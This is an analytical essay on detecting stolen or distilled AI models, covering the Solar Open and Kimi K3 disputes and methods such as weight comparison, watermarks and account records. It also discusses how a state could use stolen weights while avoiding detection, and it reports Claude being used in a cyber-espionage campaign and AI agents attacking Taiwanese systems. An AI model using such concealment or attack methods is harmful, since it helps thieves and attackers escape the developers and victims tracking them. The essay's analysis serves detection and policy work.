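The South Korean company Upstage developed Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, for a government project to build domestic AI models. It published the weights on Hugging Face and said it had trained the model from scratch, according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the rival company Sionic AI, suggested on social media that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that his evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights.

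LayerNorm weights are a small set of numbers that turn the signals between a model's layers up or down. Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how nearly they point in the same direction. For lists a and b, it is

cos = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is misleading here because LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and cluster around a common value. Take the lists 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2. High numbers in one list are paired equally often with high and low numbers in the other, so the patterns are uncorrelated. But the cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.16, or 96%, almost exactly what Ko reported. It is high because both lists average 1. Subtracting that average from every number first reduces the similarity to zero.

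Ko's own company, Sionic AI, later published this correction in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The company compared the models again with the averages removed, which turns cosine similarity into the ordinary correlation coefficient. For comparison, it added INTELLECT-3, which its developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no known connection to Solar or GLM. The table gives the results for the layer at which each pair looked most alike.

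| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | With averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known descendant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Ko should have compared Phi with GLM before accusing anyone. Phi's LayerNorm lists contain 4,096 numbers, the same as GLM's and Solar's, and the comparison would have shown him that unrelated models also score about 0.99. Comparing GLM with INTELLECT-3, a known descendant, wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because someone who saw only INTELLECT-3's 1.00 and Solar's 0.99 would probably have become more confident that Solar was a copy.

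He could have found the problem without a third model. If Upstage had started from GLM, Solar's tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer much more than GLM's thirtieth. Sionic AI compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and found an average cosine similarity of 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for mismatched ones. That gap is tiny, so any two layers would share nearly all of the similarity.

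Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, answered the accusation the day after Ko made it. He invited about 70 people from industry and government to a briefing, streamed it on YouTube and showed them the model's training logs and checkpoints, Digital Today reports. He called the similarity a statistical illusion and asked for an apology. He said a model trained from scratch could borrow architectural ideas or code for running a model, but could not reuse trained weights.

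Kim's records were better evidence than a denial because checkpoints saved throughout training should show whether the model improved from random numbers or performed well from the beginning, as a model that started from GLM would. VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* treated the dispute as over.

Sionic AI's correction doesn't by itself prove that Solar was independent, because it covers only about 190,000 LayerNorm weights out of roughly 100 billion. Sionic AI recommends checking with more thorough methods, including REEF, but Tang and colleagues found that the activations REEF compares can also be very similar in unrelated models. Anyone using a more sophisticated measure still needs to find out how unrelated models score on it.

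Adil and Aamir (2026), who built *modelDNA*, a free tool for tracing the ancestry of open-weight models, drew the same lesson from the Pangu dispute. They recall that people argued for days about the figure of 0.927 until they saw it next to the scores of unrelated pairs, so the tool prints those scores beside every result. Because Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, the tool reports a match only when the estimated probability is at least 90%, and labels anything from 50% to 90% suggestive but inconclusive.

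In a test that compared 15 public models with eight possible parents, modelDNA found all 13 true matches and wrongly flagged none of the other 107 pairs. Still, 107 pairs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1% or 2%.

### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, users of the programming tool Cursor identified the origin of its Composer 2 model from references to Kimi in the model, without any statistics. Cursor had presented Composer 2 as its own new coding model. When users pressed for an explanation, the company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

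Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. That is a fair point about how much work Cursor did, but the model is still derived from Kimi, since all of that training started from Moonshot's weights.

The episode drew the attention of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China, which included Cursor's developer, Anysphere, in a seven-month investigation of how American companies use Chinese models. They concluded that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Their report proposes standards for establishing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, according to Yeni Şafak. Such a list would help customers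 know what they are buying, but a company running stolen weights would be unlikely to declare them.

Composer 2 had a telltale name in it, which somebody hiding a model's origin would presumably try to avoid. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that doesn't depend on finding such a name. The tester asks a model for one-token answers many times and records how often it gives each one. The distance between two models' answer frequencies shows how alike the models are. The test placed Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, at a distance of 0.141 from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Repeated samples of the same model were typically 0.140 apart, so the test couldn't distinguish the two models.

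*One Token Is Enough* presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about anyone's intent. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, the test wrongly accepts 7.3% of false matches and misses 7.3% of true ones. Heavy further training can also make its results wrong. The test placed an Nvidia model, which the company openly built from Llama 3.3, closer to Qwen's models than to any Llama model.

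### Why closed weights are harder to check

In all four disputes, outsiders could download the original model and could download or at least use the suspected copy. With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, only the developer has the original weights, so only the developer can compare them with those of a suspected copy. Outsiders who pay for access can compare the two models' answers, but that evidence is weaker.

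Far fewer people would therefore be looking for a match. Adil and Aamir write that the investigations they studied took place only because someone with the right skills "happened to spend a weekend" on them. Chinese internet users noticed Llama3-V's similarity to ModelBest's model without the company's help. If someone published a model built on stolen Claude weights, volunteers would have no original weights to compare it with, so Anthropic would have to think of testing it.

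Outsiders also couldn't check the developer's conclusions. Anyone could repeat Ko's calculation and try it on Phi, because all the models involved were public. But if a closed developer announced that a rival's weights matched its own with a similarity of 0.99, nobody else could work out how unrelated models score against that developer's model. The public would have to trust that the developer had made this comparison properly, which Ko had failed to do despite running an AI company.

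A developer could reduce this problem without publishing its weights. modelDNA's stored fingerprints are about 1.5 megabytes each and contain only samples and summary statistics. A closed developer could give a neutral examiner a similar fingerprint before any dispute arose, and the examiner could then compare it with suspect and unrelated models. The examiner would still have to trust that the fingerprint came from the developer's model.

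## Telling weight theft from distillation, leaked methods and independent progress

The developer of a closed model may know only that a rival has suddenly improved, without having the rival's weights to examine. Weight theft would explain the improvement, but so would distillation, a leaked training recipe or independent development of similar training methods. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model.

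### What each explanation predicts

| Signal | Weight theft | Distillation | Leaked recipe | Convergent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | Weights traceable to the original | Newly trained weights | Newly trained weights, perhaps in a similar architecture | Newly trained weights, with some published designs in common |
| Style | Very close until the new owner retrains the model | Close, especially on the subjects the rival asked about | Some resemblance | Some resemblance, from shared data |
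| Claiming to be the other model | Possible until retraining | Possible | Occasional, from web text | Occasional, from web text |
| Shared errors | Nearly all, including odd ones | Many, including some odd ones | Many common ones | Many common ones |
| Timing | Any time after the theft, even before the original's release | After the rival can query the original | After the leak, plus a full training run | No necessary link to the original |
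| Computing power | Enough to run the model | Enough to train a new model | Enough for a full training run | Enough for a full training run and the experiments behind it |
| Account records | No requests needed | Many patterned requests | No requests needed | No requests needed |

Comparing the models' internal structure is the best way to identify weight theft, because only a copy inherits the original's weights. Account records are the best evidence of distillation, although the requests may come through a reseller.

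Style, shared errors and a model's claims about its own identity are much less useful as evidence. A stolen copy and a distilled model can both sound like the original, and even an independent model can pick up these traits from other models' answers on the web. A company's computing power would be useful evidence if outsiders could measure it, but a company that smuggles in chips is unlikely to disclose how many it has.

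Leaked methods are especially hard to distinguish from independent progress. In both cases, the rival trains its own weights and sends no suspicious requests. The developer might recognise an unusual design choice that it had never published, but the rival could have thought of it too. Proof would probably have to come from an employee's files or a recording, as in any other trade-secret case.

A rival could also combine theft with distillation by training a new model on a stolen model's answers. The new model would have its own weights, and the developer would have no record of the questions, so the developer couldn't detect the theft from either of the two best signals.

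### Why independent models make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes on ordinary questions are much weaker evidence of copying than the misread bamboo slips in the Llama3-V dispute. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

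Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more. But Kim and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors when their companies and designs differed. This may be because the models were trained on the same web pages, containing the same misconception, or because one wrong answer seems more plausible than the others. Strong models also answer most easy questions correctly, so the questions they still miss may be the ones that mislead every model.

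The strength of evidence from shared mistakes depends heavily on how often independent models give the same wrong answer. Suppose that a stolen copy repeats the original's wrong answer 95% of the time, and that the suspect and the original give the same wrong answer to all 20 questions that both miss. If an investigator assumes that independent models agree a third of the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of theft is (0.95 / 0.333)²⁰, or about 1.2 billion. If they really agree 60% of the time, the ratio is (0.95 / 0.60)²⁰, or about 9,800. Even the lower ratio is too high if the 20 mistakes have a common cause.

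The same 20 mistakes would hardly distinguish theft from distillation. If a distilled model repeated its teacher's wrong answers 90% of the time, the shared mistakes would be only about three times as likely under theft as under distillation. An investigator would do better to look for errors that a rival could have picked up only from the weights, on subjects nobody had asked the original model about.

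### Marks that pass to a distilled model

Watermarks can be more informative than errors, because some pass from a teacher to its student. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, used a watermark in which the software running a model favours words from a secret list. When they trained a second model on the watermarked answers, it acquired a slight preference for the same words. They could detect this preference even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of getting such a result by chance.

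This would help a developer work out which route a rival had taken. This kind of watermark isn't in the weights, so a rival would collect watermarked text if it distilled the model through the developer's service, but not if it distilled a stolen copy running on its own software. Finding the watermark in the rival's model would therefore be evidence for distillation through the service over the use of stolen weights.

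If the developer didn't find the watermark, it would learn much less, because some distillation involves no copied text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A student model trained on such grades learns which of its own answers are good, but its training data contains no Claude text to carry the watermark.

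Other traits pass from one model to another only if the two are already related. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model also came to prefer owls if it had started from the same base model as the first, but generally not if it had started from a different one. A hidden preference that spreads through unrelated data is therefore a possible sign of shared weights. This doesn't apply to preferences the first model expresses openly in its answers, since any model trained on those answers can learn them.

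### The accusation against Kimi K3

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, then suspended it, and brought it back on July 1. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the US government had temporarily imposed export controls on Fable and the more restricted Mythos after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and exposed Mythos' hacking abilities. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27.

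On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that let it switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he didn't explain how the government knew this. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) described the alleged distillation as theft and reported that Washington was threatening sanctions. The accusation concerned Fable's answers, not its weights.

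Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained its models on Nvidia's GB300 servers, some of them perhaps in Thailand. This makes weight theft a less plausible explanation for K3, since a company with a finished stolen model would need chips mainly to run it. Computing power could also explain some of Moonshot's progress, and if the company had more of it than outsiders thought, it needed less help from Claude.

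Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has cited watermarks as evidence. A watermark would be better evidence than a similar writing style, but outsiders would need to know what kind it was, how the government tested for it and how often the same test flagged unrelated models. A watermark inherited from Claude's answers would support Kratsios's accusation of distillation, but it wouldn't show that Moonshot had Claude's weights.

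China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis, according to a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*). The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This may well be true, but it doesn't establish what Moonshot did.

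Moonshot didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. In its launch announcement, Moonshot attributes K3's progress to changes in architecture and training, which it says made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor K2 at turning computing power into ability. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

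### How much there was to explain

thezvi's *On Kimi K3* cites a preliminary, unofficial score that puts K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The score falls between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. K3 sounds like a more sudden gain in Fortune's account, which says analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

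Moonshot itself says K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence against the simplest theory of weight theft, that Moonshot renamed Fable and perhaps trained it a little further. A copy would start at Fable's level, and Moonshot would have little reason to make it worse. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the quality of K3's pretraining about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months behind. His estimate is based on the model's behaviour and could be well off, but a lag fits a model that Moonshot trained itself.

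K3's apparent weakness at hacking is also evidence for distillation over theft. Thezvi's newsletter quotes a user who ran K3 on his own security tests and said it did worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of them. Another person's private benchmark placed it near GPT-5.5. One suggested explanation is that Fable refuses many hacking tasks, so a rival that distilled it would collect few useful examples. Someone who stole the weights would have the underlying ability and could try to train away the refusals. But Moonshot might also have left such tasks out of its training data, and two private tests are weak evidence.

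Three days after Moonshot's K3 appeared, Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that it claimed trailed only Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The two Chinese companies' similar results in the same week aren't independent evidence of convergent progress, because Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot and the US government accuses both companies of distilling Claude.

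### Whether the dates fit

The AI researchers Braden Hancock and Nathan Lambert objected to the accusation because of the timing. K3 launched only 37 days after Fable, and Fable was unavailable for part of that time. After Fable returned on July 1, Moonshot had 15 days, which is very little time to collect Fable's answers, train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on them and test the result.

Collecting the answers would have been relatively easy. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. At that rate, a company could collect more than 10 million answers in 15 days. Companies can also redirect such an operation quickly. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic saw MiniMax move nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

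Training is harder to fit into the timeline, because Moonshot could hardly have pretrained K3 after Fable came out, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. But developers refine a model after pretraining, in a stage called post-training, which can use far less data. thezvi thinks K3's post-training is closer to the American frontier than its pretraining, partly because of distillation. That would be consistent with Fable contributing late, when K3 was otherwise nearly finished.

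So the timing objection weakens the claim that Fable made K3, but not the claim that Moonshot used Fable to improve K3. It also doesn't apply to earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have distilled for months.

Fable's release dates are also weak evidence for or against weight theft. A thief inside Anthropic's systems could have copied the model before June 9, and the suspension wouldn't have affected a copy running elsewhere. If a rival showed an ability that existed only in an unreleased model, distillation through the public service would be a poor explanation. Nobody seems to have found such an ability in K3, which is still behind the public Fable.

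The commerce ministry also argued from timing, saying the accusers had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. A very short interval leaves little time for distillation, but a rival that distils each new American model would also tend to release its own soon afterwards.

### How much K3 resembles Claude

Soon after K3's launch, a screenshot spread on social media showing the model calling itself Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also reports that Greenblatt published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. One user quoted by thezvi put the share at about one in ten.

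An innocent developer could get this result too. By early 2026 the web contained plenty of text in which an assistant introduced itself as Claude, and people have reported other models, including Claude, giving the wrong name. But stray web pages seem unlikely to explain a rate of one in ten in a model whose developer presumably trained it to say it was Kimi. The mistake is also surprising for a company trying to hide what it had done, so the name is better evidence of careless training than of a plan.

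Jan Betley, an AI researcher, found a subtler resemblance between K3 and Claude. When asked whether the AI boom is a bubble, both models give a lower probability that it will burst if the question is about investing in Anthropic. A model seems less likely to pick up this bias from web text than to pick up Claude's name. But K3 could have learned it from Claude's answers, so the resemblance is evidence for distillation but not for shared weights.

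Another user noticed that K3's written reasoning follows Claude's pattern and, like Claude's, ends with decisions about formatting. Someone else joked that Moonshot was "distilling the summaries", which AI companies often show customers instead of a model's full reasoning. Someone running stolen weights could read the full reasoning, so if K3 had learned to imitate the summaries, Moonshot probably got them by using Claude as a customer. The posts that thezvi quotes are too brief to show whether K3 did, but Anthropic could check by comparing K3's reasoning with both Claude's full reasoning and the summaries.

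In *Import AI 465*, his first discussion of K3, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the model seemed brittle, as though Moonshot had tuned it to do well on benchmarks. He did not accuse Moonshot of distillation. According to Axios, Kratsios had argued in April that models built by distillation rest on "fragile foundations". Brittleness would fit that description, but tuning a model to benchmarks can make it brittle whether or not the developer has distilled anything.

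### What the account records add

The best evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude predates K3. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges, attributing more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as a single operation. Metadata from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

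According to Anthropic, Moonshot concentrated on programming, data analysis, using software tools and computer vision, and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. This is much stronger evidence than a similar style because it connects particular people with particular requests. However, Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its account.

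There were enough requests to matter: 3.4 million, or 3,400 times the 1,000 examples that some researchers needed to fine-tune a capable model. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 500 billion that Meta used to adapt Llama 2 for programming. Moonshot could have refined K3 with that much text, but it would have needed far more to pretrain the model.

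On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, as summarised in WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train K2 and K3. Moonshot released K2 before Fable existed, so Fable could only have contributed to K3.

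The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies date Moonshot's requests to Claude and GPT from mid-2025. That supports the view that Moonshot already had a long-running operation when Fable returned in July. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

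The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Others who have studied K3 disagree. Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of the model's unusually large benchmark gains, and assigned larger shares to tuning for benchmarks and to cheating on them. Of those 15 points, he attributed only 3 to imitating Claude's answers and 12 to using models such as Claude as judges. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and has no obvious reason to favor Moonshot, doubted that distillation could explain away K3's performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena runs a popular AI leaderboard, told The Information that K3 cast doubt on the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

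Account records can't settle this disagreement because they show how many questions somebody asked, and perhaps who asked them, but not how much the answers improved the new model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for strong measures against the companies, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit. The evidence makes it very likely that Moonshot distilled Claude, but it doesn't establish how much this improved K3.

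### What the published weights let Anthropic check

Since July 27, Anthropic has been able to download K3 and compare it with its own models, using the white-box methods that work best. It would have to test K3 against older, unreleased and partly trained models as well as Fable, because a thief could have taken any of them.

Anthropic could begin by comparing the models' architectures. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical description of its model, lists 93 attention layers, 69 of which use Kimi Delta Attention, a design Moonshot developed. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 alternative blocks and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that are always active. If Claude's design is very different, Moonshot would have had to rebuild a stolen model extensively, losing much of the time that theft might have saved. Developers sometimes convert one design into another, though, so Anthropic would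 still need to compare the weights.

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at low precision, but, as with Llama 2, that alone shouldn't hide a copy. If K3 matched a Claude model far more closely than any unrelated model Anthropic had tested, that would be strong evidence of weight theft, and the arguments about style would be unnecessary.

If Anthropic found no match, it could reasonably conclude that K3 wasn't a lightly altered Claude. Moonshot could still have distilled Claude, since a distilled model has its own weights, or obtained part of Anthropic's training recipe. Somebody else, such as an intelligence service, could also have stolen Claude's weights without giving them to Moonshot.

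The hardest possibility to rule out is that Moonshot ran a stolen copy of Claude on its own machines and trained K3 on the answers. Anthropic could look for a watermark that only its service adds to outputs, or check whether the requests in its records were enough to explain the resemblance. A model with many of Claude's habits but very few matching requests would be suspicious.

But Anthropic's records probably leave out some of the requests. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the companies also went through cloud providers and resellers that automatically obscure who is asking. Anthropic found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Moonshot could also have bought or downloaded Claude's answers from someone else. A shortage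 of requests in Anthropic's records could therefore mean Moonshot had a stolen copy, or only that Anthropic hadn't found all the accounts.

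## How a state could use stolen weights and keep the theft secret

Moonshot published Kimi K3, so outsiders could compare it with Claude. An intelligence service that had stolen Claude's weights wouldn't need customers, so it could run the copy on its own machines, where outsiders couldn't examine it. Whether anyone noticed the theft would depend mainly on how the service used the copy.

### What outsiders could see

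The table lists six broad uses, from least to most likely to expose the theft. The order of the middle rows is debatable because it depends on how carefully the state behaves.

| Use | What outsiders could see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model | Almost nothing | |
| Analysing intelligence | Perhaps some unusually well-informed decisions | Good spies, or another model |
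| Helping AI researchers | Faster progress, probably months later | Talent, extra chips, distillation |
| Hacking | Attacks on other people's computers | A free open-weight model |
| Training a domestic model on the copy's answers | A new model with some of the original's habits | Distillation through the developer's service |
| Publishing the copy or selling access to it | The copy itself | Very little, once the developer has tested it |

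A state that only studies the model reveals almost nothing about the theft, but it also gains little. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer built the model. But he says a thief might be able to extract trade secrets by questioning the model if the developer trained it on internal documents.

Analysing intelligence with a stolen model is more useful and nearly as private. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group had Claude search a technology company's databases and sort what it found by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked on the data for two to six hours, and a human operator reviewed the results in 5 to 20 minutes.

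Anthropic could see all this because the group was using Anthropic's service, sending several requests a second at peak. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. If the group had run a stolen copy, Anthropic would have received no requests and had no accounts to ban. The victims might still have noticed the break-ins, but no one outside the group would have seen the analysis afterwards.

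Using the stolen model to help researchers should eventually have a visible effect, because the goal is to improve the country's own AI. But outsiders could attribute the improvement to talent, smuggled chips or distillation, as many did with K3.

If a company releases a domestic model trained on the stolen model's answers, the theft is more likely to be discovered, although most people would probably take the new model for a product of ordinary distillation. Publishing the stolen model itself lets the developer test it, so a state that does this has more or less stopped trying to keep the theft secret.

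### Attacks by an unidentified model

Hacking leaves traces on the victim's computers, but they may not show which AI model was used. In July 2026, hackers ran up to eight AI agents at once against Taiwanese government systems for four days. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

The Israeli security company Dream discovered the operation through an online archive of 1,395 files. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports that the files revealed the software that directed the agents, as well as messages between the operators in Simplified Chinese. Dream still couldn't determine which AI model the hackers had used. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the hackers as using open-source models, but the two programs it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are tools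 for directing a model.

If investigators holding the attackers' files couldn't identify the model, a victim with only its server logs would have little chance. But there is no particular reason to think the model was stolen. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that Chinese models already make attacks harder to trace, because their makers don't report criminal misuse. It cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-linked groups more than double their attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. A state can therefore avoid Anthropic's monitoring by downloading a free model. It would gain from stolen weights only if the stolen model were much better at hacking than the free ones.

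Mythos can find software flaws that nobody else knows about, which might make it good enough to justify the risk. But exploiting those flaws could expose the thief, because Anthropic would presumably find many of the same ones with its own copy. If attackers kept exploiting unpublished flaws that Anthropic had just found with Mythos, Anthropic would have reason to suspect that somebody had stolen either the model or the list of flaws.

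Even then, China has another source of unpublished flaws. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo explains that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. So Anthropic would need to see many matches before theft became the better explanation.

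### When to risk a secret

A government that uses a secret advantage often risks revealing it. It can use the advantage now or save it for a more important occasion that may never come. Axelrod (1979) studied this problem for double agents, cracked codes and new weapons in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*.

Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, illustrated the choice with a dice game. His figures match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and a player who stops collects $3 for every point on the die. On average, accepting any roll earns $7, holding out for a six loses $3, and stopping at a three or higher, the best policy, earns $8.25. The player therefore needs a threshold high enough to reject poor rolls but not so high that waiting costs more than the prize.

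Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the idea to hacking. They describe a secret resource by two probabilities. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it this year. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does use it. The value of the resource is

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

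The owner uses the resource only when the stakes reach a threshold, T. In the formula, p is the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do. The discount rate, w, is the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain today, so if w is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. The owner tries each threshold and picks the one with the highest V.

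Waiting makes more sense when persistence is high, since an unused resource will probably still be there when something important happens. It also makes more sense if a few rare events matter far more than the rest. High stealth favours using the resource even for small gains, since using it probably won't end the advantage.

### A worked example for ageing weights

Suppose a state has a stolen model, and each year brings one occasion to use it. The stakes are a whole number from 1 to 6, all equally likely. Take w = 0.9, P = 0.9 and S = 0.45, which are values from one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples. If the state waits for stakes of at least 3, p is 4/6 and G is 4.5, the average of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The value is then

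V = 3 / (0.19 + 0.27) = 6.52

No other threshold gives a higher value. But this assumes the model will be as useful in five years as it is today. If better models appear and the copy loses half its value each year, a gain next year is worth only half as much as before, so w falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The threshold of 3 now gives

V = 3 / (0.595 + 0.135) = 4.11

A threshold of 1 gives 3.5 / (0.595 + 0.2025) = 4.39, which is the best the state can do, so it should use the copy at the first opportunity, however minor.

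How much the state should care about secrecy also depends on how quickly the stolen model ages. The next table keeps P at 0.9 and varies the stealth. A quiet use, such as intelligence analysis, might have a stealth of 85%, while a public release has a stealth of 0% because it reveals the theft immediately. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured the stealth of a stolen model.

| Chance that the secret survives a year of use | Copy keeps its value: best threshold and V | Copy halves in value each year: best threshold and V |
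|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1, worth 14.9 | 1, worth 5.7 |
| 45% | 3, worth 6.5 | 1, worth 4.4 |
| 0% | 4, worth 4.2 | 2, worth 3.6 |

Quiet use is worth about 3.5 times as much as open use if the stolen copy keeps its value, but only about 1.6 times as much if that value halves every year, because exposure then deprives the state of fewer valuable years. This comparison assumes that every use is equally valuable while it lasts. A state might accept exposure for a much more valuable use, or avoid a public release that would mostly help its rivals.

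The formula also overstates how much a thief would lose from exposure, because it counts an exposed resource as lost. That assumption fits a cracked code, which an enemy can replace. But Anthropic couldn't take back a stolen copy of Claude, and the thief could keep using it after the theft became public. This has the same effect as higher stealth, so a state should be more willing to use stolen weights than a cracked code.

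The thief can more easily lose its access to the developer's systems. Once the developer knows about the theft, it can close the route the thief used, and the thief may then have had the "one chance" Banerjee describes. A state that expects to steal each new model therefore has good reason to hide the first theft long after the first copy is out of date.

### How well states follow the rule

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, fits Axelrod and Iliev's model well. It relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which might have been fixed at any time, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers took great care to hide it, and it went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, a resource like this is best used quickly, which the attackers apparently did.

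The flaws that a stolen copy of Mythos found would probably have low persistence too. In the past, an attacker who found a flaw could usually count on keeping it. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. But if Anthropic were finding and reporting the same flaws with the original Mythos, the thief would have to exploit them before they were fixed. The thief would then carry out more attacks in a shorter time, which would give others more chances to notice a pattern.

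But governments don't always choose their moment well. In September 2010, China cut off exports of rare-earth metals while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released the captain within three days, and then Japan, the United States and others began funding production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China wasted an advantage that could have lasted for years. A government might likewise reveal a stolen model for a poor reason, such as embarrassing a rival before a summit.

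The inputs are also very hard to estimate, as Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge. Small errors could change which threshold is best in the example above, where thresholds of 1 and 2 give almost the same value for the ageing copy (4.39 and 4.36). The model is more useful for working out whether a change would make a thief act sooner or wait longer than for predicting when the thief will act.

Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging your own vulnerability by what you see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving its best resources for a crisis. The laboratory official who felt safe because no copy of the lab's model had appeared in China may have made this mistake. A state could have been quietly using a copy every day while saving any conspicuous use for a war.

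### Britain's Enigma secret

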